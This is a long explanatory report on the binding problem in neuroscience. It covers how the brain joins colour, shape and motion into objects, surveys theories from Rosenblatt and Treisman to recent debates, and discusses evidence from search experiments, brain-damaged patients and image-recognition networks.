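# The binding problem: how the brain joins separate features, and whether rewiring could explain it

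## What is the binding problem?

The binding problem is the question of how the brain joins information that separate groups of neurons carry. Someone who watches a red ball roll across a lawn perceives one thing that is red, round and moving, but the neurons that respond most strongly to the ball's colour and those that respond most strongly to its motion are in different parts of the brain. In its simplest form, the problem is how the brain assigns red and rolling to the ball, and green to the lawn. The term also covers a question about consciousness, which is why a person has the sight of the ball, the sound of a mower and the smell of cut grass together as parts of one experience.

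The first question took its modern form in the 1960s, while philosophers have argued over the second for centuries. Neither has an agreed answer. In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Critique of Connectionism and the Brain* (2023), the theorist Christoph von der Malsburg saw no satisfactory account yet of how mental patterns correspond to physical states of the brain.

### Neurons, synapses and visual areas

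A neuron is a cell that sends short electrical pulses, called spikes, along a thin fibre called the axon. A neuron fires when it sends a spike. The axon ends at synapses, the junctions through which one neuron affects another. Most synapses are on the receiving neuron's dendrites, the branches that collect its input. A spike arriving at an excitatory synapse makes the receiving neuron more likely to fire, and one arriving at an inhibitory synapse makes it less likely to fire. The strength of a synapse is the size of that effect. A typical neuron in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, has thousands of synapses, and it fires when their combined effect passes a threshold.

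Connections between neurons can change in two ways. In synaptic plasticity, existing synapses become stronger or weaker. In structural plasticity, or rewiring, new synapses form and old ones are removed, which changes which neurons are connected.

Visual neurons differ in what makes them fire. One fires fastest when a vertical edge falls on a particular patch of the retina, another when something red does, another when something drifts to the left. In models of vision, such a neuron is called a feature detector. Signals from the eyes first reach the cortex in V1, an area at the back of the head where each neuron responds to only a small patch of the visual field. Neurons in later areas respond to larger patches, and some of these areas specialise. Many neurons in area V4 respond to colour, and many in area MT respond to the direction of motion.

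The specialisation is a matter of degree. *Reimagining the binding problem(s) for the 21st century* (Taylor and Karakose-Akbiyik, 2026) brings together recent work from a symposium, including brain scans of the ventral pathway, the chain of visual areas that deals mainly with what things are. Researchers could identify both the colour and the form of what a person was looking at from scans of nearly every region along the chain. But the regions generally carried the two kinds of information independently, with little about particular pairings such as red with square, so features can still need joining even when the same region carries both.

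### Two objects and four detectors

A simple visual system might have only four detectors, each a single neuron. One fires whenever something red is anywhere in view, and the others do the same for blue, squares and circles. A red square alone makes the red and square detectors fire, and a blue circle alone makes the blue and circle detectors fire. In either case, the output is enough to identify the object. When two objects appear together, the output can be ambiguous.

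| Detector | Red square alone | Blue circle alone | Red square and blue circle | Blue square and red circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | fires | silent | fires | fires |
| Blue | silent | fires | fires | fires |
| Square | fires | silent | fires | fires |
| Circle | silent | fires | fires | fires |

The last two columns are identical although the scenes differ. A later neuron that takes its input only from these four detectors therefore cannot respond differently to the two scenes, whatever the strengths of its synapses.

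The ambiguity grows with the number of kinds of feature. *From Simple Receptors to Complex Multimodal Percepts* (Velik, 2012) uses six neurons, one for each of two shapes, two colours and two positions. Two objects that differ in shape, colour and position activate all six. Four different scenes would do this, because the triangle may be yellow or blue and may be above or below the other shape. In general, if *n* objects all differ from one another in each of *k* kinds of feature, (*n*!)^(*k*−1) different scenes activate the same detectors. For three objects that differ in colour, shape and direction of motion, that is 36 scenes.

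Von der Malsburg named this ambiguity the superposition catastrophe in a 1987 chapter. It arises when two objects activate the same feature neurons as a different pairing of their features would. In *Binding in Models of Perception and Brain Function* (1995), he traced the example to Frank Rosenblatt, the American psychologist who invented the perceptron, an early artificial neural network that learns from examples. In this version, the four neurons respond to a triangle, to a square, to anything in the upper half of the visual field and to anything in the lower half. Suppose a fifth neuron is meant to report a square in the upper half by firing when the "square" and "upper" neurons are both active. It will also fire, wrongly, when there is a triangle in the upper half and a square in the lower half.

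Rosenblatt (1962), in *Principles of Neurodynamics*, proposed a remedy. He considered a network that had learned a different response to each of two objects. When both objects appear, two sets of units drive opposite responses with about equal strength. He added feedback connections from the responses to the units that drive them, which makes the balance unstable. Once one response gains a slight lead, the feedback excites the units on its side and inhibits the rest, until the network is in nearly the state it would be in if the other object were absent. A spoken word such as "square" or "top" can give one response this lead. This simple form of selective attention avoids the ambiguity by taking the objects one at a time.

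In V1, a red patch on the left and a red patch on the right excite different neurons. But the brain has to recognise a square wherever it falls on the retina and whatever its size, and a system that had to learn the square afresh at every location would learn very slowly. Many models of vision therefore include neurons that respond to a feature across many positions. Von der Malsburg pointed out that if each feature generalises over position separately, the information about which features lay side by side is lost.

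Human vision sometimes pairs features wrongly. People who have too little time to look may report an illusory conjunction, in which they combine features of different objects. Errors can also occur while a person looks steadily. Arnold (2026), in *Suggestions that there is no visual binding problem ignore evidence*, describes a display in which red dots drift one way and green dots the other in the centre, while the outer region has the opposite pairing. People who look at the centre can see all the red dots drift in one direction, as though the outer dots had taken on the central pairing. Arnold offers such cases against researchers who argue that vision has no binding problem because its neurons already respond to several features jointly. The errors make it hard to maintain that colour and motion always arrive already joined, though they do not show how the brain joins them.

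### Four problems under one name

In a 2013 review, the computer scientist Jerome Feldman distinguished four problems called binding: general coordination, visual feature binding, variable binding and the subjective unity of perception. He explained the differences at length in an earlier draft, which counted only three problems and covered coordination in the introduction.

Coordination is the most general form of the binding problem. Any large system with specialised parts has to act on information that no single part holds in full. Feldman (2010), in *The Binding Problem(s)*, compared the brain to a company that builds, buys and sells even though no employee understands the whole business. He concluded from this that coherent behaviour does not require unified perception.

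Visual feature binding means joining the properties of one object, such as its colour, shape, motion and place, and keeping them apart from those of other objects, as with the red square and the blue circle. Feldman thought this problem was fairly well understood. Visual areas are laid out as maps of the visual field, and the eyes usually rest on one item at a time, so that item's features coincide in place and time. Errors appear mostly when an experimenter overloads the system, for instance with very brief displays. This explains well why mistakes are rare in daily life, but it helps less with Rosenblatt's case, in which two objects are present in one glance and the detectors respond to both.

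Variable binding is the form of the problem that arises in language and reasoning. In *John loves Mary*, John is the lover and Mary the beloved. *Mary loves John* uses the same words with the roles exchanged, so activity in the neurons for the three words would be as ambiguous as activity in the four detectors. People also understand sentences they have never encountered. *The necessity of connection structures in neural models of variable binding* (van der Velde and de Kamps, 2015) cites an estimate of 10²⁰ possible sentences of up to twenty words, far too many for each to have its own neurons. Feldman concluded that existing connections could not bind words to roles but that a temporary label could. His example was Shruti, a computer model in which the unit for *John* fires in step with the unit for *giver*. Van der Velde and de Kamps object that Shruti can infer *Mary owns a book* from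 *John gives Mary a book* only because it contains a unit for that specific fact, with connections that detect the right coincidences in firing. *Mary gives John a book* would need another such unit. Firing in step therefore selects among existing connections rather than replacing them. In their own model, any noun can link temporarily to one of a small set of general-purpose noun populations, so fixed connections can serve new sentences. Their objection also applies to vision, where a pattern of firing can bind features only if some connection lets other neurons respond to it.

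The subjective unity of perception is the fact that a person's experiences at one moment occur together, as parts of one experience. Feldman called this the deepest of the problems and thought that contemporary science could not address it. Subjective unity is easily confused with feature binding, because a person who sees a red square sees it as one thing. Revonsuo pointed out in *Binding and the Phenomenal Unity of Consciousness* that some formulations of the binding problem don't mention consciousness. A sorting machine that never confuses red squares with blue ones has solved a version of feature binding, and there is no need to suppose that it experiences anything. Whether explaining feature binding would also help explain unity is contested.

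This report covers feature binding and subjective unity. Most of the experimental work is on feature binding, and people outside vision science care about it in large part because they hope it might also explain unity.

### What a solution has to do

Von der Malsburg complained in 1995 that the debate was vague about what a binding mechanism is supposed to achieve, and listed six requirements. They include creating new groupings for each scene, storing and retrieving them, and preventing neurons from firing in response to illusory conjunctions. Three requirements, based partly on his list and partly on the speed of vision, are enough to test the existing proposals.

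A solution must work for combinations of features the brain has never encountered. Even a familiar object produces a new combination whenever it turns or the light changes. The number of possible combinations also grows quickly with each added type of feature. Suppose a visual system distinguished 20 colours, 50 shapes, 10 directions of motion and 100 positions. It would need only 180 kinds of detector to cover these features individually, but a million to cover every combination. Adding texture or size would multiply that million further.

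A solution to the binding problem must handle several objects at once. With only one object in view, almost any rule works because everything active belongs together. Linking whichever neurons are active at the same time fails with two objects. If a red square appears beside a circle of another color, this rule links red to the circle as strongly as to the square. Von der Malsburg saw the same problem in learning. Synaptic plasticity that associates all simultaneously active neurons stores wrong pairings along with the right ones, and a network can then sort them out only by comparing a great many scenes.

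The brain must also form and dissolve groupings of features as fast as perception changes. The eyes move to a new point about three times a second, so each grouping has roughly a third of a second to form, have its effect and give way to the next. If the link between blue and circle outlasts the blue circle, a red circle that replaces it may look blue.

These demands apply in full to on-demand binding, which joins features at the moment of perception, including features never seen together before. Learned binding is less demanding because it relies on connections built by earlier experience, which can take hours or days to form as long as they exist before the next encounter. Von der Malsburg thought the brain might use both. He proposed that a flexible but slow mechanism makes temporary groupings in unfamiliar situations, and that once a grouping has proved useful over time, the brain builds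 it into special circuitry that is less adaptable but faster and able to hold more.

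## Do single neurons already respond to combinations of features?

Many visual neurons respond to combinations of features, and the usual explanation is convergence. A neuron takes input from several others, and its threshold is so high that it fires only when all of them are active at once. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who recorded from single neurons in the visual cortex of cats and then monkeys, used this idea in the early 1960s to explain why a V1 neuron prefers an edge at one angle. Its input could come from a row of cells that each respond to a spot of light, so that only a line along the row excites them all. *The Importance of Being Relevant*, a review of work on feature binding, credits these recordings as the source of the proposal that specialised neurons, each tuned to one combination of features, do the binding.

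The physiologist Horace Barlow argued in *Single Units and Sensation* (1972) that sensory systems represent a stimulus as completely as possible with as few active neurons as possible. On this view, each neuron late in the sensory pathway would correspond to something about as complex as what a word refers to. Concept cells in the human medial temporal lobe, which respond to one person or thing, fit this description most closely.

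It matters whether neurons combine features before or after generalising across positions. Like the fifth neuron in Rosenblatt's example, a neuron that takes input from a "red anywhere" detector and a "square anywhere" detector responds even when the red object and the square are different objects. If its inputs are instead a red detector and a corner detector that cover the same small patch, they will rarely both be active unless one object has both features. Hierarchical models of vision therefore alternate between layers whose units detect conjunctions within a patch and layers whose units respond if any of several neighbouring units with the same preference is active. After a few rounds, the last units respond to something like a whole shape wherever it falls.

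In Maximilian Riesenhuber and Tomaso Poggio's model, a pooling unit takes the value of its strongest input. If it added its inputs instead, several poor matches scattered over a cluttered scene could excite it as much as one good match. They argued in *Are Cortical Models Really Bound by the “Binding Problem”?* (1999) that a hierarchy with such units can recognise several objects in clutter, and that critics had no good reason to think the binding problem ruled it out.

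### Counting the neurons

Giving every combination of features its own neuron would soon take too many neurons. With 10 colours, 10 shapes, 10 directions of motion and 100 places, there are 130 single-feature detectors and 100,000 full combinations. The brain has enough neurons for that, but six more features with ten values each would bring the detectors to 190 and the combinations to 100 billion, more than the number of neurons in the whole brain. Pieter Roelfsema also argued in *Solving the binding problem* (2023) that more conjunctions are possible than the visual brain has neurons.

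Representing only pairs of features takes 3,300 neurons instead of 100,000. Colour with shape, colour with direction, and shape with direction take 100 neurons each, and pairing each of these three features with the 100 places takes 1,000 each. The pairs with place are the most useful. If red and square are both at place 7 and only one object is there, it must be a red square. But neurons in later visual areas respond to large patches that may contain several objects. Without place, only 300 pair neurons remain, and different groups of objects can activate the same set of them.

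With two objects in view, the 300 pair neurons are enough to tell which combinations are present. A combination looks present only if all three of its pairs are active. With two objects, at least two of those pairs must come from the same object, which therefore has all three features. With three objects, the superposition catastrophe can happen again among the pair neurons. Suppose a red square moves up, a red circle moves down and a blue square moves down. The neurons for "red and square", "red and down" and "square and down" are all active, so a later neuron that fires when all three are active will respond to a red square moving down, although there isn't one.

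Broad tuning reduces the number of neurons needed even further. If the 100 places are treated as 10 columns by 10 rows, every object has five properties with ten values each. If shapes, like the other properties, can be arranged along a scale, a neuron can respond to a range of five neighbouring values on every property at once. Two ranges cover each scale, so 32 neurons (2⁵) cover every combination, though only roughly. Four more sets of neurons have their ranges shifted by one, two, three and four steps. Shifting leaves shorter ranges at the ends, so each scale is divided into three ranges and each of these sets needs 243 neurons (3⁵), which brings the total to 1,004. Any object excites one neuron in each set, and only one combination of values falls within the ranges of all five neurons. About a thousand neurons can therefore identify any of the 100,000 combinations exactly, including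 ones the viewer has never seen.

Coarse coding saves neurons but can confuse similar objects. Two objects excite up to two neurons in each set. Some of the neurons excited by one object, together with some excited by the other, may indicate a third combination that lies between the two and is not in the scene. This can't happen if the objects differ by more than five steps on any one property. A coarse code therefore separates a red square at the far left from a blue circle at the far right, but it may confuse two reddish, squarish things side by side. Real neurons have smooth tuning rather than sharp ranges, which would change the numbers, but a code that uses fewer neurons would probably still be worse at telling similar objects apart.

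In work included in Taylor and Karakose-Akbiyik's symposium, Peter Tse and colleagues trained people to search for a target defined by a conjunction of features. Each extra distractor normally slows such a search, but training reduced the slowing until the target nearly popped out. The improvement carried over to new locations, sizes and orientations, and even to conjunctions that people had not practised. Neurons built only for the trained conjunction would not explain this, so part of what people learned must have been more general.

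### Separate neurons for each object

Another way to avoid the explosion is to have a separate copy of the feature neurons for each object, just as computers store two objects in separate registers. *Dynamically Partitionable Autoassociative Networks as a Solution to the Neural Binding Problem* (Hayworth, 2012) calls this anatomical binding and gives a small example. Five neurons represent colour, with 10001 for red and 01100 for blue, where 1 marks an active neuron. Seven neurons represent shape, with 1100000 for a circle and 0000101 for a square. A red circle and a blue square together produce 11101 and 1100101, and so do a blue circle and a red square. With a second copy of both groups, one copy can represent the red circle (10001 and 1100000) while the other represents the blue square (01100 and 0000101), which removes the ambiguity.

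Theorists had long rejected this solution for the brain because it seemed to require one-to-one wiring. An engineer can make the first bit of one computer register correspond to the first bit of another, but a brain wires itself as it grows. No known process would match two groups of neurons cell by cell, and the groups may not contain the same number of cells. Without that matching, red might be 10001 in one group and almost any other pattern in the other, so comparing the groups directly would not show whether two objects had the same colour.

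Learning in one colour group would not carry over to another either. Hayworth imagined a system that learns to say "red" by imitating a parent while its first colour group is active. The learning changes the synapses from that group to the neurons that control speech. The second group is silent, so its connections do not change. The system could then name the colour of the first object but not the second.

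Hayworth got around this by matching whole patterns instead of single neurons. All the groups belong to one network in which every neuron connects to every other. Training gives the network stable states, which are patterns of activity that it settles into and holds. While the system learns "red", all the groups take part in the same stable state, so whatever pattern each group has becomes its piece of the state for red. Afterwards the connections between groups switch off, so each group can hold a different colour. To copy a colour, the system briefly switches on the connections from one group to another, which pulls the receiving group into its own piece of the same state. The strength of the interaction across those connections also indicates whether two groups hold pieces of the same state, and so whether two objects match.

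This removes the need for one-to-one wiring but requires a way to switch whole blocks of synapses on and off fast enough for thought or perception. Hayworth also left open how the neurons that detect a match could learn to do so in a biologically realistic way. The number of copies limits the number of objects. The visual model has two copies, each with its own spotlight of attention.

### Is there a problem to solve?

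Some researchers think that neurons tuned to combinations of features make the search for a binding mechanism unnecessary. Vincent Di Lollo argued in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in 2012 that the feature-binding problem is ill-posed because it assumes that separate modules handle colour, shape and motion, whereas visual neurons respond to several of these jointly. Jeremy Wolfe disagreed in *The binding problem lives on*, published in the same issue, and Di Lollo responded. A lasting objection to Di Lollo's position is that people can join features in combinations they have never seen before, so experience can't have built neurons for them.

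Single neurons may well respond to several features, but it doesn't follow that their responses settle which features go together when several objects are in view. Scholte and de Haan (2025) revived the argument with much more evidence in *Beyond binding*, and concluded that the binding problem may be an artefact of the theory that separate areas process separate features. Most of their evidence supports the claim that single neurons respond to several features.

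Early experimenters recorded from MT neurons to test for motion and from V4 neurons to test for colour. They found the responses they were testing for and seldom tested for anything else. When researchers imaged the visual cortex of ferrets while varying the orientation, length, direction and speed of lines together, different combinations of these properties could activate the same populations of neurons. This counts against neat specialisation, but it also means that activity in such a population does not show which combination caused it, so mixed tuning can itself produce ambiguity. The binding problem never depended on complete separation. Reynolds and Desimone (1999), in *The Role of Neural Mechanisms of Attention in Solving the Binding Problem*, said only that different neurons process an object's features "to a certain extent".

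Brain imaging also shows overlap in the features that regions respond to. Human area V5 (another name for MT), known as the "motion area", responds strongly to red–green changes and weakly to blue–yellow ones. Scholte and de Haan took such results to show that each region has its own mixture of sensitivities. But a region may carry several features without carrying their pairings, as in the scans of the ventral pathway described earlier. JohnMark Taylor and Yaoda Xu, who reported those scans, found the opposite trend in artificial networks trained to recognise objects, where later layers increasingly encoded colour and form as conjunctions. A scan pools the activity of many neurons, so it could miss conjunction neurons scattered through a region. Still, these results make it risky to infer conjunctions from overlap, or to infer what the brain does from what the networks do.

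The third kind of evidence comes from brain damage, once the best support for separate modules. Patient L.M., known for losing the perception of motion after strokes damaged area MT on both sides, could still detect slow movement. She also had trouble copying complex figures and perceiving shapes defined by cues other than motion. M.S., a standard case of colour blindness caused by brain damage, also had difficulty recognising objects and faces.

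Scholte, de Haan and colleagues then tested more than 300 stroke patients on eight visual features, including colour, shape, motion and texture. They found no consistent relation between losing a feature and damage to a particular region, not even between colour and V4 or motion and MT. Their method did detect the expected link between damage to the earliest visual areas and blind regions of the visual field. Arnold objected that the same study had linked selective motion deficits to the right temporo-parietal junction and the right lateral occipital cortex, so its evidence against specialisation is weaker than its summary suggests. Either way, a stroke destroys neurons with many preferences at once, so the resulting deficits are weak evidence about whether a surviving neuron responds to conjunctions.

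Scholte and de Haan's fourth argument uses deep neural networks, which are artificial networks with many layers that learn to recognise images. These networks never split an image into separate maps of colour and shape. They also don't need a unit for every possible combination of features, probably because natural images contain only a small share of the possible combinations. Scholte and de Haan concede that such networks lose track of objects when something hides them.

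Networks also make binding errors. Roelfsema reported that DALL·E 2, an image generator from OpenAI, sometimes drew a blue giraffe and a red zebra when asked for a red giraffe and a blue zebra. Separating features may be useful, even though it creates the binding problem. In the symposium mentioned above, Anne Sereno and Zhixian Han compared networks that process identity and location in separate pathways with networks that have a single pathway. The two-pathway networks were more accurate and learned faster, and their advantage grew with the number of objects.

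The last argument is that features in natural scenes are not independent. Certain colours go with certain textures in fruit and leaves, and people can detect objects in natural scenes within about 100 milliseconds. Scholte and de Haan attribute binding errors to experiments that flash arbitrary combinations of features, which remove the regularities that vision normally uses. The argument works badly for their opening example of a red car and a blue bicycle, because cars and bicycles come in both colours and no regularity determines which one is red.

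Brief displays don't explain every error either. Besides the steady misbinding described earlier, Arnold pointed to a pattern that rotates one way and then the other, changing between red and green halfway through each rotation. Each colour appears equally with both directions, but people report that the pattern mostly turns clockwise while it is green. They pair each colour with motion from slightly earlier, though researchers disagree about why.

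Roelfsema and Thomas Serre replied to Scholte and de Haan in *Feature binding in biological and artificial vision* (2026), which first appeared online in September 2025. They maintained that perceiving coherent objects generally requires binding across separate feature maps. In an earlier review, Roelfsema accepted that conjunction neurons exist, including neurons that respond only to red vertical lines, and he called the combinations they cover base groupings. But a neuron that responds to zebras fires for many pictures of zebras, so its activity can't be used to tell which of the edges now in view belong to this one. He argued that the brain needs a flexible process for that, and for shapes nobody has seen before, which marks the features of one object and leaves out those of others.

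In *Beyond binding*, a letter with the same main title as their article, Scholte and de Haan (2026) conceded that attention, grouping and feedback are essential when objects hide one another, when clutter or camouflage disrupts the usual regularities, or when a task requires an explicit judgement about relations. In their example, a hand is easy to recognise, but seeing *whose* hand it is may take further processing. They still argued that visual areas specialise without being segregated, and that in ordinary scenes the first pass of signals through these areas already makes many conjunctions available to later neurons. How often vision needs more than this first pass remains in dispute, and the answer depends on what "available" means.

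### What a representation must contain

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, proposed a measure. They describe a scene in two ways. The feature code *F* lists which features are present anywhere, and the object code *O* lists which objects are present, where an object is a particular set of features. A representation *Z*, such as the activity of some neurons, contains binding information to the extent that knowing *Z* reduces uncertainty about *O*:

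*I*(*O*; *Z*) = *H*(*O*) − *H*(*O* | *Z*)

Here *H*(*O*) is the uncertainty about the objects, in bits, before *Z* is known, and *H*(*O* | *Z*) is the uncertainty that remains afterward. Some of the reduction may come from knowing the features alone. Subtracting the information about features, *I*(*F*; *Z*), leaves the binding information in the narrow sense.

Suppose a scene is equally likely to contain either a red square and a blue circle or a blue square and a red circle, which gives one bit of uncertainty. The four detectors of the previous section respond identically to both scenes, so their responses don't reduce that uncertainty. They contain no binding information, however reliably they register the features. A single neuron that fired only for red squares would supply the whole bit.

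Huang and colleagues applied the measure to DINOv2, a vision transformer, which is a network that divides an image into patches and computes a list of numbers for each patch, plus one summary list for the whole image. Each test image contained 18 coloured shapes drawn from 64 possible objects (8 colours × 8 shapes), and the uncertainty about which objects were present was 39.9 bits. They trained small programs, called decoders, to predict the objects from the network's numbers. The best decoder recovered 19.4 bits (48.5 per cent) from the summary, while a decoder given the full set of patches recovered 36.8 bits (92.2 per cent).

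A decoder that could only add up weighted values from the summary recovered 5.7 bits, just 0.3 of which went beyond what the features alone implied. A decoder that could also multiply pairs of values recovered 17.9 bits. Most of the binding information that the decoders found was in products of a colour component and a shape component. The simplest model of a neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a threshold. Such a neuron could extract almost none of this information. Scholte and de Haan's argument that later stages can read out many conjunctions almost directly is therefore wrong, at least for this network's summary.

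They could fairly object that they would expect trouble with arbitrary coloured shapes, but Huang and colleagues also tested photographs of everyday scenes, using the summary together with an average over the patches. DINOv2 captured 42 to 47 per cent of the narrow binding information in the photographs, against 42 per cent for coloured shapes. Natural regularities did not make the pairings much easier to recover, although the features in photographs are also harder to learn. In computer-generated scenes of solid objects, the proportion fell from 59 to 45 per cent as the researchers lowered the camera so that objects increasingly blocked one another.

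A decoder's success doesn't prove that the network itself uses the information, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge. For each possible object, the patch decoder gave every patch a weight and then read the weighted average. When the object was present, the largest weight almost always fell on the patch that contained it. The patches contained the pairing of colour with shape, but the decoder had to select the right place to recover it.

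## How does attention help to join features?

Rosenblatt's network avoided the superposition catastrophe by responding to one object at a time. The psychologist Anne Treisman proposed something similar for human vision. Her feature integration theory, which she began to publish in 1977, holds that people join features correctly by attending to one place after another. Attending to something means giving it priority over everything else in view, which people can do without moving their eyes.

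### Feature integration theory

In *A Feature-Integration Theory of Attention*, Treisman and Gelade (1980) divided vision into two stages. In the first, the visual system registers simple features across the whole visual field at once, whether or not the person is attending to them. Colours, orientations and directions of motion each have their own maps. Nothing at this stage connects the red in one map with the vertical edge in another.

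The second stage requires attention. Later versions of the theory include a master map of locations, which registers where things are but not what they are. Attention selects a place on this map, and the visual system forms one object from the features that the other maps hold for that place. If a red square is on the left and a blue circle on the right, attending to the left joins only red and square. The features stay joined after attention moves on, but may separate again as memory fades.

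Treisman and Gelade proposed that vision can join features without attention but needs attention to join them reliably. In their theory, this is why people don't see loose colours and shapes wherever they aren't attending. Knowledge of the world prevents some wrong pairings, since people are unlikely to see a blue sun in a yellow sky. Where knowledge doesn't help, features may be paired at random.

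*The Importance of Being Relevant* recounts Treisman's later suggestion for how the brain might use attention to join features. The parietal cortex, a region towards the top and back of the head that processes spatial information, would scan V1 and V2 one place at a time through connections that run back to them. It would select a place, suppress places that contain unwanted features and strengthen the signals from the attended object.

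### Searching for a letter

The theory predicts that adding items to a display will barely slow a search for a single feature, because the person needs only to detect activity in one map. To find a conjunction of features, the person has to attend to the items in turn, so each extra item should add about the same delay.

In Treisman and Gelade's first experiment, six people looked at cards with 1, 5, 15 or 30 coloured letters and pressed a key to report whether a target was present. The other letters were always brown Ts and green Xs. In the conjunction condition, the target was a green T, which shared its colour with the Xs and its shape with the brown Ts. In the single-feature condition, it was any blue letter or any S. Each additional letter added 28.7 milliseconds to the time people took to find the green T, but only 3.1 milliseconds to the time for the blue letter or the S. With 30 letters,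 the fitted lines give response times of about 1.26 seconds for the conjunction and 0.54 seconds for the single feature.

When there was no green T on the card, each extra letter added 67.1 milliseconds, a little over twice as much as when there was one. An item-by-item search would produce roughly this ratio, because people would check about half the letters on average before finding the target, but would have to check them all to be sure it was absent. With a single letter on the card, people identified the green T as quickly as the other targets. This also fits the theory, because features can't be mispaired when there is only one object.

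Two further experiments tested whether searching for conjunctions is slow only because it is difficult. In one, people searched for a conjunction among letters whose colours and shapes were either easy to distinguish or very similar. Similarity nearly tripled the time added by each letter, from 20.5 to 55.1 milliseconds, but in both cases search time rose in a straight line with the number of letters. In the other, people looked for a medium-sized ellipse among larger and smaller ones. Like the green T, it resembled both kinds of distractor. This search was even slower, sometimes taking three seconds, but the times levelled off as the display grew, so difficulty alone does not produce the straight line.

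The straight line has other possible explanations. Pashler (1987) objected that people probably move their eyes when a display is large, so the delay per item may partly measure eye movements. He added that a jump from one item to five gives little information about small displays. Search could also slow down if vision examines all the letters at once but divides a fixed capacity among them, so that each letter gets less as the number grows. People can also use one feature to narrow the search, for instance by ignoring everything that isn't green.

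After 1,664 trials of practice, two of Treisman and Gelade's participants still showed no sign of finding the green T at a glance, but the people whom Tse and colleagues trained came close. Their improvement makes slow search look less like a fixed limit on joining features. According to the Psychonomic Society's *AP&P Digital Event*, a commentary on Treisman's legacy, later research on search concentrated on what guides attention, and either left the claim about binding implicit or denied it. Conjunctions are often harder to find than single features, but search times do not show that joining the features is what makes them harder.

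### Illusory conjunctions and guessing

Errors in joining features offer more direct evidence. In 1982 Treisman and Hilary Schmidt briefly showed people two digits with a few coloured letters between them. People's main task was to report the digits, which drew attention away from the letters, but they then reported the letters and their colours too. Roelfsema gives the example of a person who reports a brown T after seeing a blue T and a brown R. In such experiments, people who knew which letter to attend to generally perceived it correctly.

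*Illusory conjunctions and the cerebral hemispheres*, which describes Treisman and Schmidt's findings, notes that people swapped features more often than they reported features that weren't in the display. This suggests that they weren't only guessing. Suppose a display contains three letters, each in a different one of five possible colours, and someone sees the T but misses its colour. A random guess would be right one time in five, match one of the other letters two times in five, and be a colour that wasn't shown two times in five. Guessing would therefore produce as many reports of absent colours as of swapped ones.

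This control doesn't rule out guessing, because people may guess from the colours they noticed. Someone who saw brown somewhere has good reason to answer "brown" for the T. Swaps would then outnumber the other errors even if nobody saw a brown T. Someone who guessed this way would have registered the features but lost the pairing, which is a failure of binding but not an illusion.

Another explanation is that vision registers each feature's place imprecisely. Treisman and Gelade discussed a 1975 model by the psychologist George Wolford in which features of neighbouring letters change places, with a probability that depends on distance and time. For example, two letters might be one unit apart, and vision might register each colour's position with a random error whose standard deviation is half a unit. If vision gives the colour that seems leftmost to the leftmost letter, it will swap the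 colours about 8 per cent of the time, or about 0.2 per cent if the letters are twice as far apart. On this view attention prevents errors by registering places more precisely, and no separate "glue" is necessary.

Treisman's theory can account for much of this, since it also relies on shared location to pair features. Researchers still disagree about whether unattended features have no usable position or only a blurred one. Blurred positions would more easily explain why errors would be most common between neighbouring items.

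### Patient RM

A patient known as RM had two strokes, the first in 1991 when he was 54, that damaged both parietal lobes. Stacia Friedman-Hill, Lynn Robertson and Treisman reported in 1995 that he often combined the shape of one letter with the colour of another. Reynolds and Desimone relate that he did this with only two letters in view, even after looking for up to ten seconds, so guessing after a glimpse can't explain his errors. He did much better at tasks that demand less attention, such as detecting an item that stands out from the rest.

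RM's descriptions suggest that he was reporting what he saw. *Patient Reveals Clues to How Brain 'Binds' Images Together*, a UC Davis news release about the study, quotes him as saying that a letter "keeps shifting colors" or that "the color is floating off to one side". He also swapped sizes and, in a later study, directions of motion. Healthy people can also misbind while looking steadily, as with the drifting dots that Arnold described.

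RM was also very poor at judging where things were, on the screen or relative to each other. Both Treisman's theory and the blurred-place account would predict his errors from this loss. His case is therefore strong evidence that joining features depends on a representation of space, but weaker evidence that attention joins them.

*A world unglued*, a review of simultanagnosia (an inability to see more than one object at a time), describes a task that Ewa Wojciulik and Nancy Kanwisher gave to RM. He had to read a coloured word while ignoring a white one, and he did badly. He was also at chance when he had to say which of two words was coloured. Yet his reaction times showed indirectly that his brain had registered the correct pairings of word and colour. The parietal cortex may therefore be necessary for perceiving and reporting a pairing, even when earlier areas already contain it.

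Other patients suggest that binding has several parts. GK, who also had damage to both parietal lobes, could join lines into shapes but had trouble joining shapes with colours. *Seeing without a Scene* describes a woman with Bálint's syndrome, the group of disorders that usually follows such damage, who looked at an opaque yellow water jug and called it a "pitcher of lemonade". She got the shape and colour right but assigned the colour to imagined contents. A later section discusses whether such patients have a less unified experience.

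### What attention changes in neurons

A neuron's receptive field is the patch of the visual field to which it responds. Reynolds and Desimone traced the binding problem to the large receptive fields of neurons in later visual areas and described how attention can reduce the problem.

In the key experiment, from 1985, Jeffrey Moran and Robert Desimone recorded from neurons in monkeys' V4 and inferior temporal cortex, a later area that responds to complex shapes. They placed two stimuli in a neuron's receptive field, one that excited it strongly and one that barely did. The neuron fired strongly when the monkey attended to the effective stimulus and weakly when the monkey attended to the other, although the effective stimulus had not moved.

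Reynolds and colleagues later found that, without attention, a neuron's response to two stimuli is a weighted average of its responses to each alone. If a neuron fires 40 times a second to one stimulus and 10 times to the other, it might fire 25 times to both together. Attention shifts nearly all the weight to the attended stimulus, so the rate moves close to 40 if the first is attended and close to 10 if the second is. Desimone and John Duncan had explained such effects as a competition in which neurons that respond to different stimuli suppress one another, and signals from outside the visual cortex favour the neurons that respond to the attended stimulus.

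One neuron responds to vertical bars of any colour and another to dark bars of any orientation. Both fire when a pale vertical bar and a dark horizontal bar lie within their receptive fields, but both would also fire for a single dark vertical bar. Attention removes the ambiguity in this simple case. When a monkey attends to the pale vertical bar, the first neuron keeps firing and the second nearly stops, so almost all the remaining activity comes from the attended bar.

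The size of the effect varies. In area MT, one group of researchers found large changes in neurons' responses when a monkey attended to one of two moving stimuli, while another found much smaller changes in a similar experiment. If the smaller changes are typical of some tasks, unattended objects still affect the response in those tasks, and attention only partly removes the ambiguity.

### Binding by raised firing rates

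Roelfsema also links attention to binding, but in his proposal attention does not have to select a location. He pointed out that people can attend to one of two overlapping objects, so selecting a location would not separate them. In his account, the neurons that respond to an object's features form a group when they all raise their firing rates above those of neurons responding to other things.

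Vision would do this in two phases. During roughly the first 100 milliseconds, signals sweep forward from V1 to later areas. Neurons tuned to combinations of features respond, producing the base groupings described in the previous section. Over the next 100 to 300 milliseconds, feedback from later areas and connections between neighbouring neurons spread extra activity through the representation of the attended object. Roelfsema calls this incremental grouping. It needs only local cues, such as whether two pieces of line meet or have the same colour, so it also works on unfamiliar shapes.

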